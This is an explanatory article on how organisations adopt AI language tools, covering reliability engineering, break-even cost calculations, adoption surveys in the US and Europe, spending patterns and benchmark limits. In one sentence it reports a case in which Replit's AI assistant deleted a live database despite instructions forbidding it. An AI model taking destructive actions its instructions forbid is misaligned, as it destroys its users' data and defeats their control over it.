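# Early and uneven adoption of AI language tools in organisations: its causes and costs

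## What does it mean to adopt an AI tool before it is mature?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text or code in response to instructions. Since OpenAI released the chat assistant ChatGPT in November 2022, firms and public bodies have used tools built on LLMs for letters, contracts, software, medical notes and customer enquiries, often before they could establish how reliable the tools were for that work. Critics call this premature. Defenders reply that organisations learn to use a new technology by using it, and that people working by hand also make mistakes. The dispute is hard to settle while those involved mean different things by "adopt", "mature" and "too early".

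### Models, chat assistants and AI agents

LLMs are a form of generative AI, which produces text, code, images or sound. During training, software adjusts the strength of a vast number of connections inside the model until its output fits the examples. Programmers do not write the model's rules by hand, and researchers still poorly understand what goes on inside it. To find out whether an LLM can do a particular job, an organisation therefore has to try it on that job, and more than once, because the same request can produce different answers.

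The AI tool an employee uses is a product that contains one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts, distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. With a chat assistant like this, a person asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it.

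An AI agent is an LLM connected to other software so that it can take a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code, changing a record or making a purchase. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say that generative AI commonly produces material for a person to use, while an agent plans and acts without continuous human intervention. An agent may therefore act on its own mistake, whereas a chat assistant's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it.

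### Four meanings of adoption

Saying that an organisation has "adopted" an AI tool can mean that staff have access to it, that some of them have used it at least occasionally, that they use it regularly, or that the organisation has redesigned its work around it. The American polling company Gallup tracks AI at work on its page *Artificial Intelligence*, which gives a figure for something close to each of these.

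| Meaning | Nearest survey measure | Share | Who and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Says the organisation has integrated AI technology or tools to improve its practices | 49% | US employees, August 2026 |
| Any use | Uses AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% | US employees, August 2026 |
| Regular use | Uses AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% (daily: 16%) | US employees, August 2026 |
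| Redesigned work | Strongly agrees that AI has transformed how work gets done in the organisation | 14% | US employees in organisations that have implemented AI, May 2026 |

The questions cover AI in general, not just LLMs. More employees use AI at work than report that their employer has integrated it, so at least 4% use it without reporting that integration. The 14% is a share of a smaller group than the other figures and comes to roughly 7% of all employees. It also measures opinions about change, which are weaker evidence than direct observation of the work. Even Gallup, which collects such figures, restates the 49% of employees as 49% of US organisations, although a single large organisation can have thousands of employees.

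The later rows of the table matter more than the first for judging what is too early. An unused licence wastes only its fee, but an organisation that has rearranged its work around a tool has far more to lose if the tool turns out to be unreliable. It will also find it harder to go back, and it may have let go the people who used to do the job by hand.

### Mature for which use?

Whether an LLM tool is mature depends on how it is used, because the same model can be ready for one job and not for another. A model that writes database queries might get 98 in 100 right. An analyst who asks for a draft, reads it and runs it on a copy of the data loses a few minutes to each bad query. If the company connects the same model to its live database, with permission to change and delete records, one bad query may destroy a year of orders, even though the error rate is the same. *Towards a Science of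 AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in which the AI assistant of the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

An AI system's success on hard tasks is also a poor guide to its success on easy ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, calls the capabilities of such systems "jagged". Leading systems answered expert-level science questions yet struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer work. These particular failures date quickly, but an employer who tells staff to use AI by default still decides before knowing whether it will do a given task well. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calls this blind adoption. In its model, a blind user adopts whenever the average gain across all tasks is zero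 or more, and so accepts a loss on some tasks without knowing which.

Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from capability and divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means that an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness means that its performance holds up when someone rewords the request or a connected tool fails. Predictability is how well users can judge from the agent's stated confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Safety, in their narrow sense, concerns how severe the consequences are when the agent fails.

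Their measure of consistency distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two agents each complete half of their tasks. The first always succeeds on the same half and always fails on the rest, while the second has an even chance on every task. The measure averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed, so the first agent scores 1 and the second 0. An employer can give the first agent the half it does well and keep the rest for people, but can't divide the work that way with the second. A less capable system can likewise be highly reliable within a narrow range of tasks, and therefore mature for them.

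### What reliability engineering consists of

Aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which failures are expensive have long practised reliability engineering: the testing, monitoring, limits on access, backups and recovery plans that keep failures rare and small. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, carry its methods over to AI. They hold that a claim of reliability is valid only together with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence. For an organisation that is about to adopt an LLM tool, the work comes to roughly this:

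- Define failure for the task. A correct answer that exposes private data counts as a failure too, as does one that an agent reached by going beyond its permissions.
- Describe the operating conditions: who will use the tool, on what material, and with what other software.
- List the ways in which each part could fail, with the cause, the warning sign and the remedy for each.
- Test whole tasks before release, repeatedly, and include reworded requests, time-outs and malicious input as well as clean cases.
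- Give the tool the least access that the task requires, and put the check on consequential actions somewhere the tool cannot alter it.
- Release in stages, and keep a way to undo what the tool has done.
- Monitor it in use, and record each incident together with its cause and the correction.
- Test again whenever the model, the instructions, the data or the connected software changes.

Organisations that expect to finish testing before launch are caught out by the last item, because evidence about one configuration may not hold for the next, and a supplier can change the model behind a product without the customer asking. Pan and colleagues also stress that incident records don't give a failure rate unless someone records how much work the tool did, since ten failures in a month could come from 200 tasks or from two million.

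The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the people who design or run an AI agent system should decide which actions need human approval, such as deleting critical records, and should never leave that decision to the agent. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and, until security practices and standards mature, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

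All of this takes staff time, which is one of the costs of adoption. The date of adoption does not determine how much of this work an organisation does, since an early adopter may do most of it and one that adopts years later may do none.

### The break-even test

How reliable an AI tool needs to be depends on how much harm its errors cause. Adoption is premature when the tool is used at a scale where the expected harm from errors and the effort of checking, for everyone affected, together outweigh the benefit.

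Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. The tool produces a draft in 5 minutes, an employee checks it in 15, and one draft in ten is so poor that the employee redoes the task by hand. The average time is

5 + 15 + (0.1 × 60) = 26 minutes,

a saving of 34 minutes per task. Now suppose that 2% of the outputs also carry an error that the check misses, and that each of these later costs 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, to repair. Spread over all tasks, that adds

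0.02 × 2,400 = 48 minutes.

The expected cost rises to 74 minutes, and the tool loses 14 minutes per task against doing the work by hand.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If a repair takes 40 hours, the tool breaks even when about 1.4% of outputs contain a missed error. If the error rate stays at 2%, it breaks even when a repair takes a little over 28 hours. The example also assumes that people working by hand never make such errors. If 1% of the hand-made versions contained one, the total time for working by hand would rise to 84 minutes, 10 minutes more than with the tool. The test should count only the *extra* errors that come with the tool, and for some tasks there may be fewer errors than before. The test also omits some considerations about timing, such as the value of waiting for a better tool or of learning early.

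Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, generalises the test by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra missed errors per task to get the break-even time for dealing with an error. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Lijo applies this to an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with management consultants, on a task they had chosen because GPT-4, now an old model, handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% of them were right; those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and 60% were right. On those figures, the tool saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo, which few clients of a consultancy could manage.

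Many published calculations stop at the equivalent of the 26 minutes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared 2025 models from OpenAI and other companies with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the experts did. Including the time for an expert to review each draft, and to do the task by hand when the draft fell short, reduced the gain to 1.12 times with one attempt and 1.39 times with repeated attempts. This calculation understates the gain in one respect, because it assumes a full redo of every draft that failed to beat the expert's, although graders most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but subpar. It also overstates the gain by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Graders put roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures in that class.

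*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of LLM adoption in information systems and security operations, also includes the cost of validating outputs and correcting errors. But it assumes that the finished work is as good as human work, so it leaves out the cost of any extra errors that checking misses.

### Whose costs, and whose error rate?

In the worked example, if the adopting firm spends the 40 hours repairing its own error, it loses 14 minutes per task and may notice the loss. If a client spends them, the firm records only the drop from 60 minutes to 26, a gain of 34 minutes per task, and has reason to use the tool for more of its work, although firm and client together are worse off. Whether the deployment is premature therefore depends on whether the client's time is counted, even though the tool and everyone's competence are the same. Lijo describes the cost of a missed error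 as "paid by someone, often someone else". That person may also be a colleague in another department, in which case the team using the tool reports a success while the firm as a whole loses.

The other difficulty is measuring the 2%. Missed errors are by definition unnoticed, so an adopter learns how common they are only by having someone independent recheck finished work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, finds that every pilot reports accuracy but almost none reports whether the tool gives any sign when it is wrong, or whether a reader can trace its citations. Those two properties largely determine how much work checking takes. A tool is worth using even if staff review every output when checking is much quicker than doing the work, as in copying fields out of documents, but not when checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

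Without a measured error rate, people check as much as they believe they need to. Lijo tested the effect of a wrong belief by having AI reviewers check AI-drafted financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. Reviewers whose instructions stated the true rate let no wrong figures through. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, the reviewers spent much less effort, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. The reviewers were software following costs stated in their instructions, so the result is not direct evidence about employees. It does show how too little checking can look like time saved when the error rate has not been measured.

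To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below a given level, an adopter must find no errors in a sample of about three divided by that level. For the 1.4% at which the example breaks even, that means auditing about 210 finished outputs of the same kind of task. The measured rate also depends on what the auditor counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, tools that turn a medical consultation into a written note, and found that the share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. Expense is a weaker reason than time not to measure, since finding and verifying the errors in 565 notes cost about $530 in model calls, while the slow part was feeding the consultations to the scribes in real time.

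## How many organisations and workers use these tools, and how unevenly?

At the end of 2025, one US survey estimated that 18% of firms used AI, another that 41% of workers did, and a third that 78% of the labour force had an employer that did. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared the three surveys for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
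|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (US Census Bureau) | Someone at each firm, in no specified position | The firm used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 18% of firms, December 2025 |
| Real-Time Population Survey (academic economists) | Individual adults | The person uses generative AI for their job | 41% of workers, November 2025 |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta) | Senior executives | The firm uses AI | Employers of 78% of the labour force (54% for LLMs), November 2025 |

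### Why the US figures run from 18% to 78%

Estimates of AI adoption can differ widely and all be correct, depending on whether they count firms that use AI, workers who use it, or workers whose employer uses it. In a hypothetical economy of ten firms, nine have 10 employees each and one has 910. If only the large firm uses AI, and 300 of its staff do so, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 30% of workers use it, and 91% of workers are employed by an adopter. The US economy is less lopsided, but 95% of its firms have fewer than 50 employees, and these firms employ just 27% of the workforce. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more workers employ 56%, and large firms are also the most likely to use AI.

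Allen considers these differences in unit and sample the most likely main reason for the spread. A later Census result suggests that they explain only part of it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted the Census answers by employment and got 32% instead of 18%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure and the executives' figure.

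Wording is one of them. The Census Bureau originally set out to capture substantial use of AI, and Allen suggests that respondents may still take its question to mean more than incidental use. The question also covers only the last two weeks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the Atlanta survey asks executives about their personal use of AI before it asks about their firm's, which may lead them to confuse the two.

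Survey results also depend on who answers. Around 10–11% of Census respondents in late 2025 said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Even if all of them worked for adopters, the adoption rate would rise only from 18% to about 29%, which is not enough to explain the gap. Firms that told the Census Bureau that their workers use AI in work tasks employ 41% of the workforce. If 41% of all workers use generative AI, both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms uses it and almost nobody elsewhere does. The surveys cover slightly different workforces, but it is more likely that many people who fill in the Census form don't know about their colleagues' AI use or don't count it, which might explain the gap. Employees who use AI without telling anyone widen the gap further. Executives, by contrast, may feel some pressure to report that their firm is keeping up.

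Allen recommends using the Census survey to estimate the share of businesses that use these tools, the population survey to estimate the share of workers who do, and the executives' answers as an upper bound on how many workers have access. Surveys by consultancies require the same caution. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) notes that nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey reported regular use in at least one business function, but 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

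### A question that changed twice

The Census series is the best guide to growth as long as the question's wording stays the same. From September 2023 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% at the start to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", and the measured share jumped to about 18%.

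The Bureau had found in interviews that firms were answering no while using AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Some did not see themselves as producers of goods or services. Ramp, an American company that issues corporate payment cards and publishes research on its customers' spending, quotes these findings in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Ramp welcomed the new wording, having called the old figures implausibly low for nearly a year. A Census economist who worked on the survey opposed it because the Bureau would lose the ability to follow adoption from 2023 onwards. Both had a point, since the old wording missed a great deal of AI use in office work, but a chart that joins 10% to 18% makes the change in wording look like a jump in adoption. The effect also varied by industry. According to Allen, measured adoption rose by 47% in professional services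 and by 159% in manufacturing, so ranking industries by growth across the break is unreliable too.

The second change came on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, traces the new name to a presidential executive order. The new form also lists different examples, including coding and customer service agents. The share of firms answering yes was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name and 24.2% in the first with the new one. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of firms answered "do not know" after the change, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

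The wording stayed the same for the eleven months between the two changes. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts adoption at 17.3% of firms in the first half of November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Single surveys are noisy, but the Bureau approaches each firm once every 12 weeks, so six successive surveys cover the whole sample and their average is steadier. That average rose from 17.9% to 23.3% in 36 weeks, an annual growth rate of about 47%. The newest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 25.0%, from a survey using the "Super Intelligence" wording.

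Under the original question, adoption had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025. The fall from 68% to 47% may be a real slowdown, but the original question covered a narrower kind of use, so comparing the two rates can't confirm it. Firms have become better at predicting their own AI use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper reported on by TechInformed, compared what firms expected with what they did six months later. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were.

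The Real-Time Population Survey found that the share of workers using these tools rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025, a relative increase of 31%. Gallup's figure for August 2026 is 53%, but it includes workers who use the tools only a few times a year. Daily use has grown faster in Gallup's surveys, from 8% in mid-2025, as Allen reports, to 16%.

### Which firms use AI, and for what

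Bonney and colleagues had answers from about 117,000 businesses, collected between November 2025 and February 2026. The sample is very large, but only about one in ten of the firms approached replied, and firms interested in the subject may have been more willing to reply.

Use rises with size, except at the bottom. Bonney and colleagues call the pattern J-shaped, because the very smallest firms use AI slightly more than those just above them. Willison's averages of the six surveys to 4 October 2026 show the same shape:

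| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Differences between industries are at least as wide. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives AI use rates of 39.7% for the information sector (which includes software and publishing), 33.9% for finance and insurance, and around 14% for retail, compared with a national rate of 19.8% in early May 2026. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50–60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

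Most adopting firms (57%) used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the survey. The most common were sales and marketing (52% of adopters), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Firms seldom used it in production, distribution or sourcing. Workers' use was similarly narrow. Among firms whose staff use generative AI, 65% reported that staff use it for three tasks or fewer. In 85% of these firms, staff use it for writing or editing, in 50% for finding information or technical help, and in 47% for document analysis.

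A firm's adoption of AI and its workers' use of it do not always go together. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. If both answers refer to the same period, at least 5% of firms have workers who use AI although the firm itself does not report using it. The reverse also happens, as when a retailer buys software that sets prices with AI but no employee types requests into it. The risks differ between the two cases, since a firm can hardly test or monitor a tool it doesn't know its staff are using.

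Two thirds of adopters said they used AI only to help people with existing tasks. Of the firms that had replaced some tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Two per cent of firms reported employing fewer people because of AI. Firms that used AI in more functions and had invested more in it were more likely to report such reductions. They also tended to report better commercial performance, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

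### Europe: many users, few heavy ones

Official and central-bank surveys give different results in Europe, as they do in the United States. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least 10 employees used one or more of eight listed AI technologies in early 2025. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the European Commission surveyed around 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries in December 2025, and about 70% reported some use of AI (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*). The nine months between the surveys explain some of the difference, but the ECB's figure also includes firms that are only experimenting.

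The ECB survey of euro area firms shows more about how heavily firms use AI, because firms graded their own use. Only 7% called it significant. Large firms were much more likely than those with a handful of employees to use AI at all (87% against 60%), but the share reporting significant use was 7–8% in every size class. Significant use varied more by country than by firm size, with nearly one in five firms in the Netherlands and Belgium reporting it.

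The share of euro area workers who use AI on the job doubled in two years, from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. These figures come from an ECB survey in 11 countries, reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*. Bick and colleagues found much lower rates in six European countries in January and February 2026, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. They surveyed different countries and asked only about generative AI, but the gap still makes the level of use in Europe less certain than its upward trend.

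Bick and colleagues asked workers in the United States and several European countries the same survey questions. They found that 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, against 32% in the European countries. The gap in hours was proportionally larger. US workers spent 5.2% of all working hours using it, roughly double the share in the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple that in Germany, France and Italy.

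Comparing firms is harder. On the one question that both official surveys asked, about using AI to produce goods or services, US firms led by 7% to 4% in early 2025. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as for production. Bick and colleagues apply this pattern to the US and project that 34% of US firms would have counted as adopters under Eurostat's definition. When the Census Bureau asked its own broader question in November 2025, the figure was 17%, half that projection and below the EU's 20%. Bick and colleagues argue that the Bureau still undercounts, because firms recall more uses when given a list of specific technologies than when asked one general question. That is plausible, but the American lead is still better established for workers than for firms.

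The gaps are also growing, at least in percentage points. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, use rose by 3.6 points among workers in the US and by 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. Among European countries, the standard deviation of firms' adoption rates rose from 4.9 points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025. But the EU-wide rate rose from 8% to 20% over the same years, so the spread did not widen relative to the average.

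### How spending concentrates

Surveys that count users don't distinguish a firm with one subscription from a firm that runs its software development on AI. Spending data do, though imperfectly. For *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) asked US executives in March 2026 how much their firms would spend on AI that year, including software, hardware, training and technical support. More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. The employment-weighted average was $2,068, up from $1,358 in 2025 and more than ten times what the typical firm planned to spend.

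Card and invoice data from Ramp show an even steeper slope. In *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, Ramp gives monthly spending per employee among more than 70,000 US businesses:

| Firm | AI spending per employee per month, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median | $11.38 |
| Top 10% | $611 |
| Top 1% | $7,449 |

The median firm spends about the price of one subscription per employee. A firm in the top 1% spends about 650 times as much, and Ramp later revised its July figure upwards, to $7,976. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), the top 1% of firms account for the vast majority of what businesses pay model developers.

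Ramp's customers are not representative of American businesses. In September 2026, 55.9% of them paid for an AI product, more than double the share of firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. But payment data like Ramp's can also understate AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that such data miss free tools and AI features inside other software. Ramp's own index does not support its claim that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%", since Ramp reported that new adoption was slowing in August 2026.

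Spending is a poor measure of how much businesses use AI when prices change. Businesses pay for much of their heavier use by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. The average price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, so the same money bought about 69% more. The top 1% spent 9.7% less per employee in August than in July, which could reflect cheaper tokens, summer holidays or less interest, and the group is small enough that its figures fluctuate. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending by Ramp's customers reached a new peak in October, 1.65% above September.

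Even heavy use still mostly follows office hours. Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use holds steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, as their general card spending does. If AI agents working unattended made up a large share of use, the weekend drop should be smaller. The pattern suggests that a person usually starts the work, though they may then leave agents running for hours.

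### What explains the unevenness?

The link between firm size and AI use is partly arithmetic. If each employee has a 5% chance of using AI, independently of the others, the chance that a firm of *n* people has at least one user is 1 − 0.95^*n*. This is 23% for a firm of five and practically 100% for a firm of 250, although employees at both are equally likely to use AI. Allen makes the general point that large firms more easily meet the threshold for counting as AI users. Size must matter in other ways too, because the link also appears among individual workers, where this arithmetic does not apply. Bick and colleagues found that 53% of US workers in workplaces with more than 250 employees used generative AI, against 26% in those with fewer than 10.

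The kind of work people do seems to matter more than the size of their firm. The St. Louis Fed concludes from Ramp's data that industry matters much more than firm size. In all seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, more than half of workers in computing and mathematical occupations used generative AI, compared with fewer than 27% in personal services. University graduates were 25 percentage points more likely to use it than other workers, and those aged 45 or under were 14 points more likely than older workers. Some of this reflects skill, and a lack of AI skills is the barrier that euro area firms name most often. But graduates also do more of the reading and writing that LLMs can help with. In the ECB's worker survey, about a third of non-users said AI was irrelevant to their tasks, and 41% said they had no interest in using it.

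Bick and colleagues estimated how much of the gap in AI use between Europe and the United States comes from differences in the mix of workers and firms. They calculated the gap that would remain if each type of worker in each type of firm used AI at the American rate and only the mix differed. For example, if the rate of AI use is 25 percentage points higher among graduates than among others, and a country's share of graduates is 10 points lower, education explains 2.5 points of its gap. Across the six European countries, the mix explained an average of 6.1 of the 10.9 points, with occupation, industry and firm size together accounting for twice as much as age, education and sex. The mix explained the whole gap in Sweden but none of it in the United Kingdom, where the mix alone would predict higher use than in the United States.

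Management accounts for some of the rest. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes on merit and deals with poor work. Workers whose employer scored one standard deviation higher on these practices were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI. A British government survey found a similar pattern in 2023, when 2% of firms in the lowest tenth for management practices used AI, compared with 20% in the highest tenth. When Bick and colleagues also included whether employers encourage AI use, they could account for nearly all of the transatlantic gap. But employers presumably encourage AI most where it is already useful or popular, so encouragement may be a result of use as well as a cause. Training did not predict use once they took encouragement and access to tools into account.

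Even before LLMs were sold commercially, firms that had already invested in digital technology were quicker to take up AI. In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2024) examined a 2018 survey of 850,000 US firms. Fewer than 6% used any of five AI technologies, and those that did also tended to use cloud computing and robotics. In *Artificial Intelligence: what drives adoption in EU countries?*, Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026) found a similar association across 24 industries in 15 EU countries. Adoption was higher where firms had more digital skills and had earlier invested more in how they organise work. It was lower where firms reported a lack of data or expertise, or incompatible systems, and in industries with high staff turnover where rules made it hard to hire and fire.

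Associations like these do not show whether earlier investment causes later adoption or whether some firms just like new technology. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tries to separate the two explanations using remote work. During the pandemic, some firms had to offer remote work, whether or not they wanted to, because rivals for the same staff did. Schubert uses this pressure to predict how much remote work each firm took on, then compares the predictions with later job advertisements. Firms that advertised 10 percentage points more of their jobs as remote in 2021–22 because of this competition for staff mentioned generative AI in 0.4 percentage points more of their advertisements in 2023–24. Across occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points.

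Schubert argues that remote work made firms buy cloud systems, organise their data and hire technical and managerial staff, which later made AI cheaper to introduce. The method assumes that pressure to offer remote work affected AI hiring only through remote work itself. That assumption might fail if the places where rivals offered remote work were also the places where people with AI skills lived, although a second version, which uses commuting times from before the pandemic, gives similar results. Job advertisements also reflect a firm's official plans better than its daily use of AI. Still, this is the strongest evidence that the unevenness has causes from before ChatGPT, and that a firm can't remove them just by buying licences.

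Young firms have fewer old systems to fit AI into, and Ferrando and colleagues found more intensive use among euro area firms founded around or after late 2022. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* reports that 10% of the small US firms founded in 2025 had paid for an AI service within six months, a level that an earlier group took over six years to reach. This comparison exaggerates how much faster young firms adopt AI, because there was little generative AI to buy during much of the earlier group's six years.

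### Is this faster than the computer and the internet?

Cette and colleagues, citing earlier work by Bick and co-authors and by Allen, state that AI has spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies, which are those used throughout the economy. The comparison for workers rests on good survey design, because Bick and colleagues modelled their question, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", on one about computers that a US government survey asked workers every few years between 1984 and 2003. The same government survey covered the internet. Researchers can therefore compare the share of people who say they use each technology at all, a given number of years after it arrived.

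How quickly generative AI spread depends on the starting date chosen. It reached 41% of US workers within three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but that was more than five years after OpenAI first sold access to an LLM in 2020. Adoption of AI in the broad sense had been slow, and the share of EU firms using it barely changed between 2021 and 2023, at about 8%.

Using a computer at work in 1984 also required more of employers than using generative AI does now. The employer usually had to buy the computer, find room for it and teach someone to run it. Generative AI reaches people through computers and internet connections they already have, often free of charge, so it is not surprising that it has spread faster. The computer question covered whether people used a computer but not for how long, so it can't show whether work has come to depend on AI more quickly than it came to depend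 on computers.

The spread of these tools can therefore fairly be called rapid, especially among workers. Intensity of use is also growing quickly, but from a low level. Daily use among US employees doubled in about a year but still reached only 16%. Generative AI is involved in 5.2% of all US working hours, which is roughly an eighth of its users' own working time. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that executives themselves use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A small minority of firms use the tools intensively and are quickly increasing their use, and these firms account for most of the spending. The typical adopter has a few subscriptions and uses them mainly for writing and searching, so it could still withdraw with little disruption if the tools proved unreliable.

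## How reliable are the tools at real work?

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra gets close to full marks on some of the hardest tests researchers have set for AI. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the model has to operate a computer. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave the model tasks from its own office, such as designing a graphic and planning an experiment, and the work met 65% of the requirements on average. These results are compatible because they measure different things.

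### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for grading the answers. Its designers tend to choose clear questions with easily checked answers, since grading by hand is slow. A lot of office work is unclear and hard to check. For example, an employee asked for "something short on our energy costs" has to work out who will read it, which figures to trust and when to come back with a question. Epoch AI compares the reliance on benchmarks to searching under a streetlight, and proposes giving up some rigour to try AI on tasks that people do regularly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark.

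Even benchmarks built from professional work leave out some of its difficulty. As of September 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5% for AI agents on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Brand and Burnham reviewed an earlier state of this benchmark along with two others, and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. They think high scores would mean that professionals delegate more work to AI, but not that AI can do a whole job.

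Scores also depend on how the tester counts repeated attempts. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success each time it tries a task, and gets five independent tries:

| What the tester counts | Score |
|---|---|
| At least one success in five attempts | 99.8% |
| Average over all attempts | 70% |
| Success in all five attempts | 16.8% |

A mathematician looking for one proof can accept the performance in the top row if someone can tell the valid proof from the failed ones. A payroll department needs the right result every month, so the bottom row is closer to its situation.

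### The arithmetic of long tasks

The same multiplication applies within a single task. If an agent has to get *n* steps right and has the same independent chance *p* of success at each, its chance of getting them all right is *p*^*n*.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | Length at which half of runs are flawless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 8% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 61% | about 69 steps |
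| 99.9% | 98% | 95% | about 693 steps |

An agent that gets 99 steps in 100 right still fails about two in five of its 50-step tasks. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer (last column), so a modest improvement per step can turn an agent that usually fails at a long task into one that usually finishes it.

Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors, an error rate of *e* per step falls to *e*(1 − *c*). With a 1% error rate and four in five errors repaired, 0.2% of steps still go wrong, and the chance of completing 50 steps with no unrepaired errors rises from 61% to 90%. With a 5% error rate and the same share repaired, the chance for 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Self-correction works well in programming, where a failed test shows that something is wrong. It works less well for a letter that misjudges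 a client's mood, because nothing signals the mistake, and not at all for a payment that the agent has already sent and can't recall.

Errors are rarely independent, though. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and every step succeeds, while the other half are hard and each step succeeds 98% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but 68% of 50-step runs are flawless instead of 61%, because all the errors fall in the hard tasks. For a given average, such clustering always makes the simple formula too pessimistic.

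Clustering also weakens the usual remedies, such as taking a majority vote or adding a reviewer. If three copies of a model each have an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three misread the same questions in the same way, the figure stays at 10%, and a fourth copy used as a reviewer will probably miss the mistakes too. Firms that use the same model may then make the same mistake at the same time, whereas human clerks would mostly make different ones.

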